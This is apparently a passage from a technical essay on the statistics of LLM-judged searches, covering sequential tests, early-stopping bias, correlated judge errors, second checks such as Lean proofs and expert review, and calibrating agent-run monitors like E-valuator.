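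The money in this bet equals Wald's likelihood ratio, but other bets are also valid. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses an e-value for counts of successes in a model of drug approval. Applied to this judge, that e-value multiplies the money by 1.79 for each acceptance and 0.66 for each rejection, so it takes six straight acceptances to reach 20, while Wald's bet takes three. Wald's bet makes the money grow fastest if the judge accepts correct candidates 90% of the time, but the e-value bet loses less when the judge rejects a correct candidate.

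A rule that allows checks at any time usually needs more data to detect a real effect. The e-value in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* spreads its weight over many possible effect sizes, most of which don't occur, so with no real effect it rarely comes near the threshold. If a team knows in advance when it will check, a boundary designed for that schedule will often detect a real effect sooner.

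The guarantee also depends on the judge accepting wrong candidates no more than 30% of the time. If the rate is 40%, the average payout on \$1 rises to \$1.29, and the gambler makes money on average even though the null hypothesis is true. Three straight acceptances would then occur for 6.4% of wrong candidates, which already exceeds the 5% limit.

### Early stopping exaggerates effects

A valid boundary limits how often a trial reports an effect that doesn't exist, but it doesn't make the reported size of the effect accurate. A trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials with a true effect of 0.35 and ten looks with Pocock's boundary. The average estimate was 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.23 in those that didn't.

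Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, looked for this effect in real trials. They found 91 that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and 424 others that addressed the same 63 questions without stopping early. The reviewers who chose the matching trials couldn't see the results. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. (The relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.)

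The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, a stopped trial would show a reduction of about 43% on average. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no significant benefit. The exaggeration depended heavily on how many outcome events, such as deaths, the stopped trial had recorded.

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
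|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the number of events. They recommended rules that require many events before a trial can stop.

Four groups of statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the comparison was circular. Trials stop early because their results are good, so sorting them by whether they stopped partly sorts them by result, and the groups would differ even if nothing were wrong. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that averaging all the trials corrects the exaggeration, and that leaving out the stopped ones would bias the average the other way. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney defended particular cancer trials, including one that stopped with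 only 90 patients, when three-year survival was 30% with the new treatment and zero without it. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials overestimate benefits, but considered the bias modest, correctable and a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment.

Bassler's group replied that they had also compared the stopped trials with all the trials combined, as Goodman had once recommended, and the ratio was still 0.85. For cancer and blood diseases, their main comparison gave 0.75, close to the overall figure.

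Goodman and colleagues are right about the pooled evidence, and Bassler and colleagues are right to warn anyone who reads a single stopped trial. Suppose many people each toss a fair coin, stop if it lands heads, and otherwise toss once more. Half of them get heads at once and report 100% heads. A quarter get tails and then heads and report 50%, and a quarter get two tails and report 0%. The average report is 62.5%. But dividing the total number of heads by the total number of tosses gives 50%, because the people who stopped early contribute fewer tosses.

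The same thing happens when a team tests a new agent against an old one and stops as soon as the new one is clearly ahead. The new agent may well be better, but the measured lead is probably too large. The team can avoid this by measuring the lead again on fresh tasks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends that researchers explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Benchmark reports could include the same information.

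### Whether the stopping rule should matter

All these corrections depend on what the researchers planned to do. Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them as data arrive, think this dependence is a mistake.

Suppose a judge's verdicts match human labels in 9 of 12 cases, with the third error on the last case. If the tester had planned to check 12 cases, the chance that a judge that was only guessing would get 9 or more right is 7.3%. If the plan was to continue until the third error, the chance that a guessing judge would last at least 12 cases is 3.3%. The same result is therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first. A Bayesian would say that the tester's intention is not evidence about the judge.

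This view follows from the likelihood principle, which says that all the evidence in the data about a hypothesis lies in how probable the hypothesis makes those data. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the general argument to a 1988 book by Berger and Wolpert and give a short proof. Once the data are known, the stopping rule determines whether the study stops, and it does so in the same way whichever hypothesis is true. For a study that stopped after $n$ observations,

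$$\frac{P(\text{data, stop at } n \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data, stop at } n \mid H_0)} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)\times 1}{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)\times 1}.$$

The stopping rule cancels, leaving the right-hand side equal to the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds in favour of $H_1$. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

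The usual worry is that a researcher could keep sampling until the data support a false claim. This is much harder to do with a Bayes factor than with a p-value. For example, a test might compare the hypothesis that an average is exactly zero with the alternative that it follows a standard normal distribution. If a researcher needs 10,000 observations to get a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor for those same data favours zero by about 15 to 1.

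In 2014, Rouder supported the Bayesian case with simulations, which de Heide and Grünwald (2017) describe and repeat in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. He ran 20,000 studies with data from each hypothesis and stopped each study when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among studies that ended with given odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in that same proportion, so the odds were accurate despite the optional stopping.

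Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses, reply that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the method would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) sets out this view and attributes it mainly to the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A 5% test supports a claim because it would have avoided a false positive at least 95% of the time. A researcher who tests 1,000 times would get a false positive more often than not, so a positive result from that researcher is very weak evidence, even if the final data are identical to someone else's.

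Bayesian methods can have the same problem. With a prior that treats every possible average as equally likely, the usual 95% interval for the average excludes zero exactly when a 5% test is significant. Someone who keeps sampling is then certain to exclude zero eventually, even if the true average is zero. Bayesians reply that anyone who thinks zero is a serious possibility shouldn't use that prior. That is fair, but it means that protection against optional stopping depends on the prior.

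De Heide and Grünwald argue that this is the central issue. Rouder drew the true effects in his simulations from the same prior he used in the analysis, so the odds were right on average over that prior, but not necessarily for any particular effect. A Bayesian whose prior expresses their beliefs can accept this, but most researchers use convenient default priors that nobody fully believes. De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into four types. Type 0 priors, which suit certain parameters that both hypotheses share, cause no trouble. With Type I priors, the odds are right only on average. Type II and III priors cause more serious problems, since they violate the likelihood principle and Rouder's check isn't defined for them. Even so, De Heide and Grünwald agree that a Bayes factor with optional stopping can still work better than an ordinary p-value.

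Optional stopping can guarantee a false stop when the operator assumes the wrong error rate for the judge. Suppose the operator believes that the judge accepts any wrong candidate 30% of the time, but it accepts one particular wrong candidate 65% of the time. Three calls on that candidate would all return acceptances 27% of the time. If the operator instead keeps calling the judge until the likelihood ratio passes 20, with no lower boundary and no limit on calls, the candidate is certain to pass eventually.

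Bayesians and frequentists agree more than the dispute suggests, since both can use the Bayes factor. When the null hypothesis fixes all the probabilities, the Bayes factor against it is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the null hypothesis is true. Bayesians use the Bayes factor to update the odds on one candidate, which an operator needs when deciding whether to trust an answer. Frequentists use it to limit how often wrong candidates pass, which the operator needs when designing the loop.

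### Matching the tools to judged searches

A judged search can repeat its checks in three different ways, and each needs its own correction.

| What the system repeats | Example | Statistical problem | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many candidates, one look each | Judging 50 answers until one passes | Multiple testing | A stricter threshold for each candidate |
| One candidate, many looks | Calling the judge again on the same answer | Sequential test | Wald's test or an e-value |
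| One run, a check at every step | Watching an agent as it works | Monitoring | A test of the whole sequence of scores |

The chance of at least one false positive often rises sharply when there are many candidates, as Shaffer notes in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*. The 92% risk calculated earlier for 50 tries at an impossible task is much higher than the 32% for 50 tests on accumulating data, because the tests on accumulating data share most of their data. Dividing a 5% total risk equally among 50 candidates gives the earlier limit of 0.1% each. If the number of candidates has no cap, the operator can allow the $i$th candidate a false-positive risk of $0.05/(i(i+1))$, which adds up to 5% over an unlimited search. The limit is 2.5% for the first candidate and about 0.05% for the tenth.

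Ludbrook warns against using this kind of correction for repeated looks at the same data, where it is needlessly strict. For ten looks, it requires a p-value of 0.005, about half Pocock's threshold of 0.0106. Applying Pocock's threshold to separate candidates is a worse mistake, because at least one of 50 wrong candidates would pass 41% of the time.

When the judge evaluates one candidate many times, the stopping rule has to count rejections as well as acceptances. A loop that stops at the first acceptance ignores the rejections, which is how the risk of a false stop reached 83% within five rounds in the earlier agent example. Wald's test uses the same calls but lets each rejection offset almost two acceptances. An e-value suits a loop where the number of calls the budget will allow isn't known in advance.

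Many systems face both problems because they judge many candidates, say 50, several times each. With the judge that accepts 30% of wrong candidates, an operator could require six acceptances in a row. If the calls were independent, a wrong candidate would pass 0.07% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 wrong candidates passes would be below 4%. However, only 53% of correct candidates would pass.

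In monitoring, the scores at successive steps of a run depend on each other, so multiplying the likelihood ratios of single steps would count the same evidence repeatedly. The test has to use either the probability of the whole sequence of scores so far or a threshold based on the highest score in complete runs. Sadhuka and colleagues combine the two for agents.

The null hypothesis determines which error the 5% limits. It should be that the run will succeed if the aim is to avoid abandoning good runs, and that the work is unfinished if the aim is to avoid false stops. In the second case, the candidate changes whenever the agent edits a file, so acceptance of an earlier version isn't evidence about the current one. The operator should reset the evidence to 1 for each new version and divide the 5% between versions, as for separate candidates.

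Group-sequential boundaries are most useful outside the search itself. Suppose people label two judges' verdicts in batches, and the team wants to stop as soon as one judge is clearly better. This is very close to a clinical trial, so the team can use an O'Brien-Fleming boundary if the checks follow a fixed schedule, or error spending if the schedule is irregular.

None of these tools removes an error that the judge makes every time it evaluates the same candidate. A false positive rate of 30% could mean that every wrong candidate has a 30% chance of being accepted on each call, as the calculations above assume. It could also mean that the judge always accepts a fifth of wrong candidates, perhaps because they contain a mistake it can't detect, and accepts each of the rest on 12.5% of calls. The rate on a single call is the same in both cases. After three calls, the share of wrong candidates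 accepted every time is 2.7% in the first case and 20.2% in the second, where it never falls below 20% however many calls are made.

The calculated likelihood ratio would triple with each acceptance, even though the real evidence would not grow at that rate. Even a rule that passed every correct candidate would also pass a fifth of the wrong ones, so it could multiply the odds that a candidate is correct by at most five. On the task where 2% of candidates are correct, repeated acceptances could raise the chance that a passing candidate is correct to at most about 9%, while the formula for independent calls would put it at 98% after seven acceptances.

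## Confirming a positive verdict before the search stops

A search can confirm each acceptance with a different check, because rerunning the same judge can't remove a mistake that it makes every time. A judge that takes little compute assesses every candidate and steers the search. When it accepts a candidate, a second check decides whether the search ends. If the second check rejects the candidate, the search resumes.

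```
for attempt in 1 .. budget:
    candidate = generate(task, earlier attempts)
    if the cheap judge rejects it:     continue
    if the second check accepts it:    return candidate
return nothing
```

### The error rate that matters

The second check sees only the wrong candidates that have already fooled the first judge. Its false positive rate on those, $g$, can be much higher than its rate on wrong candidates in general. If $t_2$ is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, the precision after both checks is

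$$\frac{t_2\,tp}{t_2\,tp + g f(1-p)}.$$

In the running example, the first judge accepts a correct candidate on 1.8% of tries and a wrong one on 4.9%, so its precision is 27%. The table adds a second check with $t_2 = 0.9$ and a budget of 50 tries.

| Wrong candidates that also fool the second check ($g$) | Precision | Correct stop | False stop | Second checks per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 27% | 26% | 71% | 0 |
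| 90% | 27% | 26% | 70% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 40% | 35% | 53% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 57% | 43% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 87% | 53% | 8% | 2.2 |

With $g$ at 5%, the second check doubles the number of correct answers, even though it rejects a tenth of the correct candidates it is given. The search continues after each false alarm and often finds a correct candidate later. The check runs only about twice per search, so it can use far more compute per call than the first judge.

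If $g$ equals $t_2$, the second check discards candidates at random. Resuming the search also gives wrong candidates more chances to get through. On a task the generator can't solve, a search of 50 tries ends in a false stop 12% of the time if $g$ is 5%, and 72% if $g$ is 50%.

A modest correlation between judges is enough to raise $g$ a lot. Suppose both judges accept 5% of wrong candidates. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

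$$g = f + \rho(1-f).$$

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.21 increases $g$ from 5% to 25% and lowers precision from 87% to 57%. Making both judges five times stricter at a correlation of 0.21 would only lower $g$ to 22%.

An average correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that value across ten model judges and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, gives the same number and stays below 4.8 however many such judges an operator adds. The measured correlation covers all errors, including wrong rejections, so an operator still has to measure $g$ directly by labelling candidates the first judge accepted and running the second check on the wrong ones. In the running example, labelling about 80 acceptances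 would yield about 60 wrong candidates. If the second check rejected all 60, the rule of three would put $g$ below about 5%.

### When more judges lower precision

A search can check a positive verdict by having several judges vote before it stops. Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random, and the majority verdict across the calls was final.

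| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted, nine calls instead of one | 50.7% to 53.4% | down by a quarter |
| Change in correct answers accepted | 93.1% to 95.5% | up by 7% |
| Tasks on which nine calls raised the precision limit | fewer than 40% | 86% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On GPQA, the gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, eight extra calls produced no gain. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass.

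Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that win a majority of $k$ calls, where $k$ is odd. Iyengar proves that $k$ calls lower the precision limit for a task exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Voting hurts when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger percentage than correct ones. On MATH-500, it increased wrong acceptances by about 5% and correct ones by less than 3%.

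Two of Iyengar's examples show the difference. In both, 40% of the candidates are correct. Six in ten wrong candidates pass 75% of judge calls, and the rest pass 5%. The last column, which is not in Iyengar's paper, is for a rule that requires three acceptances in a row instead of a majority.

| Correct answers | Precision with one call | Majority of very many calls | Three acceptances in a row |
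|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 56% | 50% | 70% |
| Each passes 60% of calls | 46% | 53% | 36% |

In the first row, majority voting can't help the correct answers, because the judges give them the same verdict every time, but it raises the deceptive wrong answers' chance of passing from 75% to near certainty. Requiring unanimity filters out some of those wrong answers. In the second row, the judges' verdicts on correct answers vary, so a majority vote lets those answers through and a unanimity rule rejects most of them. An operator can't tell which rule is better without repeated verdicts on labelled candidates. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, since the better method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or confined to a few.

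Extra calls also use compute that could generate more candidates. When Iyengar counted a judge call as using the same compute as a new answer and fixed the total budget, always using nine calls on GPQA fell 3.8 points short of the best plan in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points for always using one. Forecasts can also overstate the gain from extra calls. A model that used the same judge error rates for every task predicted a gain of 10 points from nine calls with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain.

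### Finding a check that makes different mistakes

Switching to another model to confirm a verdict helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree substantially more often if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers.

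The most accurate judge available may therefore be the wrong choice for a second check. Suppose judge X accepts 5% of all wrong candidates but 40% of those the first judge accepted, while judge Y accepts 15% in both cases. If each accepts 90% of correct candidates, precision in the running example is 45% after confirming with X and 69% after confirming with Y.

Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even at high reasoning effort. Passing cases from the decision model to an LLM judge brought only small gains. The study can't identify the cause, which could be the training data, unstated conventions in the grading rubrics, or disagreement among the human raters.

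The options below run roughly from the most shared errors to the fewest.

| Second check | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge again | One more call | Anything the judge gets wrong every time |
| Another model | One more call | Mistakes the two models share |
| A judge with different evidence | Collecting the evidence | Faults that the evidence doesn't show |
| A state check or executed test | Writing it; each run is cheap | Requirements nobody wrote a check for |
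| A formal proof checker | Translating the claim and its proof into code | A formal claim that differs from the intended one |
| A human expert | Hours of scarce attention | Subtle gaps, and facts outside the expert's field |

Agreement among judges of the first two kinds is weak evidence because, as in the red-teaming study, judges can be almost unanimous and still wrong. Giving the same model different evidence can help, because a judge that reads an agent's closing message can be fooled in different ways from one that looks at screenshots of the app. Another option is to ask the judge about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a model which asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so a contradiction reveals an error without any labels. But a judge that consistently believes a false claim will accept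 it and reject its negation, so it will pass this test, as will any other judges that share the belief.

A test that runs the work is harder to fool than a model judge, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. A program that reads well but crashes on an empty list may get past any number of model judges, but it will fail the first test that includes an empty list. This advantage shrinks if the same model wrote the program and the tests, since it may omit the empty-list case from both.

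### What experts found in 212 accepted proofs

Mathematics offers an unusually well-documented case of experts checking solutions that a model has accepted. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, and a verifier, also a model, looks for flaws. Aletheia then revises the solution or starts again. Google DeepMind (2026), which built Aletheia, says it can also report that it has failed.

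It returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Human reviewers reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

| Human verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The precision of Aletheia's own checking was therefore 31.5% if any valid proof counts, and 6.5% if the proof has to answer the right question. The agent is a year old, so these figures are not current. But a better verifier of the same design could still accept valid proofs that answer the wrong question, as this one did 50 times. Most of these errors arose because a technical term has more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. The verifier could check every step against the wrong reading and find no fault.

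The human check also had two stages. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first discarded weak solutions quickly, accepting that some judgments would be unreliable. This left the specialists with 27 candidates, about an eighth of the original number. The 13 good solutions were about half of these. The quick pass may have thrown out some correct proofs, so the 68.5% isn't exact.

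The specialists spent the most time checking whether someone had already solved the problem. In the current count, nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature and four appear to be new. The number of apparently new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team searched further, and again after outside experts and the public saw the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, gives an earlier split of five new and eight old.

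Expert verdicts can conflict as well. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof of Problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought that a step the agent had justified by "standard comparison theorems" was not rigorous enough. They debated it and still disagreed, so Feng and colleagues used a proof from another run instead. This is a sensible way to handle a split verdict in a search, because a new attempt may take much less work than settling the argument.

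### What a proof checker leaves to people

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, at a cost of very roughly \$100 to \$1,000 per result. Few institutions could have experts read 722 research papers, so a mechanical check is especially valuable.

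About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This figure is from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for all ten results in an earlier, much smaller release in August.

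OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

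None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that Lean works. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the error would probably have been in one of those even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects any proof that depends on a wrong sign.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all three numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof is then valid and the search stops on an answer to a different question. This happened 50 times with the Erdős problems.

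Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper is a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. A system that accepted any paper with working Lean code would have treated all of these main results as confirmed.

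Comparing the two statements can take minutes or months. One of OpenAI's most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line formal statement that uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that those definitions are right.

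Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran to 13 million lines. The Xena post describes a first attempt to compile it that ran out of memory, and a later one that succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, lent by Anthropic. Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof, so its false positive rate is tiny but not zero.

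Formal checking used to take far too much work for most searches. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising one 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours per textbook page and 20 times as long per research page. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. At that speed, a search for proofs can use Lean as its second check and leave people to read the statement. They should read it before the search starts, because a mistake in the statement affects every candidate.

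### Choosing how many checks to use, and which

Suppose a false stop does $C$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and a check costs $c$, measured in correct answers. If a fraction $q$ of the candidates reaching the check are correct, and the system would otherwise return them all, the check is worth running when

$$C(1-q)(1-g) > q(1-t_2) + c.$$

The left side is the harm from the false stops that the second check prevents. The right side is the value of the correct answers it rejects, plus the resources needed to run it. With the first judge's precision of 27% and $C = 1$, a second check with $g = 0.05$ is worth up to two-thirds of a correct answer each time it runs. With $g = 0.5$, it is worth about a third.

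This formula assumes that a rejected correct answer is lost for good. That is right for a system with one attempt, but too pessimistic for a search that can resume. In the search with $g = 0.05$, where precision is already 87%, a third check might accept 90% of the correct candidates reaching it and half of the wrong ones. Leaving aside the resources it uses, this check does more good than harm in a single attempt only if $C$ is above 1.3. In a search with 50 tries, it lowers false stops from 8.0% to 4.3% and correct stops only from 53.0% to 50.7%, so it does more good than harm whenever $C$ is above about 0.6.

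The third check would run about 65 times per 100 searches. If $C$ is 1, each run can cost at most about 2% of what a correct answer is worth, which probably rules out a human expert. The limit rises to more than half if $C$ is 10.

The choice of check should depend on which mistakes the existing checks miss. An operator can read a few dozen wrong candidates that passed and ask what would have exposed them. If an agent claimed to have changed a record but hadn't, a database query will catch the error, while another model reading the same transcript probably won't. If the candidates answered the wrong question, the operator should revise the task description before adding another check. Wald's test can set the number of repeat calls to one judge, but only if those calls are close to independent.

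When a candidate has to pass several checks, their order affects the total cost but not which candidates survive. With two checks, the total cost is lower if the first is the one with the lower ratio of price to share of candidates rejected. A test suite that costs \$0.10 and rejects half of the candidates should therefore come before a panel of models that costs \$1 and rejects 70%. By the same calculation, expert review should come last in most searches, as it did in the Erdős study, where the specialists examined 27 solutions instead of 212.

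## Setting a threshold that limits false stops

A second check removes many false stops, but the operator still has to decide how high a candidate must score before the search may end. The operator can first set a limit, such as "at most 5% of failed searches may end in an acceptance", and then use labelled searches to find a threshold that meets it. This is safer than trying several thresholds on old cases and keeping the one that looks best.

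### Which 5% to limit

In a failed search, every candidate is wrong, so the system should return nothing. If $S_i$ is the judge's score for the $i$th candidate and $N$ is the largest number of tries, the threshold $c$ has to satisfy

$$P\Big(\max_{i\le N} S_i > c \;\Big|\; \text{every candidate is wrong}\Big) \le \alpha.$$

The formula uses the highest score because one score above $c$ on any try ends the search. A 5% limit on some other rate can allow far more false stops, as these figures for 50 tries show.

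| Rate that the operator limits to 5% | Failed searches that may end in a false stop |
|---|---|
| Wrong candidates that the judge accepts, with independent errors | 92% |
| False stops as a share of all searches, if one search in ten fails | 50% |
| Failed searches that end in an acceptance | 5% |

Calibrated scores don't provide this limit either. A score is calibrated if, for example, candidates with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Suppose a calibrated judge gives 99% of candidates a score of 0.995 and the other 1% a score of 0.5. An operator who accepts only scores above 0.99 will accept about half of the wrong candidates, not the roughly 1% they might expect. Out of 100,000 candidates, 495 with the high score and 500 with the low score are wrong, so the operator accepts 495 of the 995 wrong candidates. This example reverses one by Sadhuka and colleagues, in which a calibrated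 score leads a monitor to flag half of all good runs.

Retrying adds to the problem because calibration describes an average over all candidates, while a search keeps going until it finds an unusually high score. If the generator can't solve a task, every candidate that scores 0.995 on it is wrong.

As with Wald's test, the limit alone doesn't determine how far to trust an accepted answer. If the generator can't solve 900 of 1,000 tasks, a 5% limit allows 45 false stops. If the search also finds correct answers to 80 of the other 100 tasks, 64% of the accepted answers are correct.

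### How E-valuator sets its threshold

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, applies a limit of this form to the opposite mistake. It monitors an agent and ends runs that look likely to fail, and it limits the share of good runs that it ends by mistake. It works as follows:

1. A verifier scores each run after every step. The operator collects complete runs, labels each one by whether its final output was correct, and splits the runs at random into two halves.
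2. On the first half, the method trains one simple classifier per step to estimate the chance of success from all the scores so far. It converts this estimate into a density ratio $M_t$, which measures how much more likely the scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
3. For each successful run in the second half, the method records the highest value that $M_t$ reached at any step.
4. It sorts these $n$ highest values in ascending order and uses the $k$th as the threshold, where $k$ is the smallest number for which $P(\text{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta$.
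5. In use, the system ends a run as soon as $M_t$ exceeds the threshold.

If $g_t$ is the classifier's estimate at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the share of all runs that succeed, the density ratio is

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of succeeding, the ratio is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$.

Taking the maximum reduces each run to one number, so it doesn't matter how many steps the run had or how strongly its scores depended on each other. In step 4, $\alpha$ is the share of good runs that the monitor may end, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produces a threshold that exceeds this limit. With 200 successful runs and both values at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum. Four of the 200 runs, or 2%, exceed it, which leaves a margin below the 5% limit in case the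 sample is unlucky.

If the density ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would allow a threshold of $1/\alpha$ without this step. But the classifiers only estimate the ratio, and the sorted values protect against their errors.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of maths problems and general or medical questions. They used two agents that call tools (Aviary and OctoTools) and a third, Claude Sonnet 4, that reasoned step by step. The verifiers were weak, with an average AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70. E-valuator stayed within its limit on every dataset. These are the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a limit of 40%.

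| Method | Good runs ended | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score, with the limit as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's own score, with a threshold from sorted maxima | 12% | 36% |

Recalibrating the verifier's scores didn't reliably keep false stops within the limit either. Few operators would accept losing 40% of their good runs, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how a method would perform under a strict limit.

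According to the paper's introduction, E-valuator kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of its tokens on one dataset. The detailed result for the MATH benchmark is weaker. E-valuator kept 86% of the accuracy (49% of problems solved instead of 57%) with 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. Three of the competing methods did worse than random skipping because they needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy.

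*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time the raw score falls below a calibrated threshold. On MATH, the simpler monitor caught a similar share of wrong solutions and caught them earlier, after about half of the steps. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where a threshold on the raw score did badly. The results probably differ because the later study used a much better verifier, so a single score was already informative and combining scores added less.

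Schirmer and colleagues also tested the version of E-valuator that uses $1/\alpha$ as its threshold. With the small model Mistral-7B as the generator, this version exceeded its false-stop limit at both 5% and 10%, while the version with sorted maxima stayed within both limits.

### Calibrating on failed searches

E-valuator limits how often it flags good runs as failures. It doesn't limit how often it misses failed runs, which is what matters for false stops. Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, but they don't test this.

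For a judged search, the swap means calibrating on failed searches. The operator records the highest score the judge gave in each one, sorts these maxima and takes a threshold near the top of the list. A new search may then stop only on a candidate that scores above the threshold. The density ratio is optional because the guarantee holds for any score.

Schirmer and colleagues calibrated their simple monitor on failed runs, and it stayed within its limit on MATH but raised many false alarms in doing so. The error they limit is slightly different from a false stop. Their monitor misses a failed run only if the run passes every check, so that error depends on the run's lowest score, whereas a search stops falsely if any candidate passes a single check, which depends on the search's highest score.

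Neither paper discusses how to collect the failed searches, but the definition of the maximum implies that each search has to continue past its first acceptance. Logs from a live system end there, so they leave out any higher scores that later tries would have received. Suppose an old threshold accepted 5% of wrong candidates, and the operator uses its logs, from searches of up to 50 tries, to set a new threshold meant to stop 5% of failed searches. Even with unlimited data and independent scores, the new threshold would stop about 13% of them.

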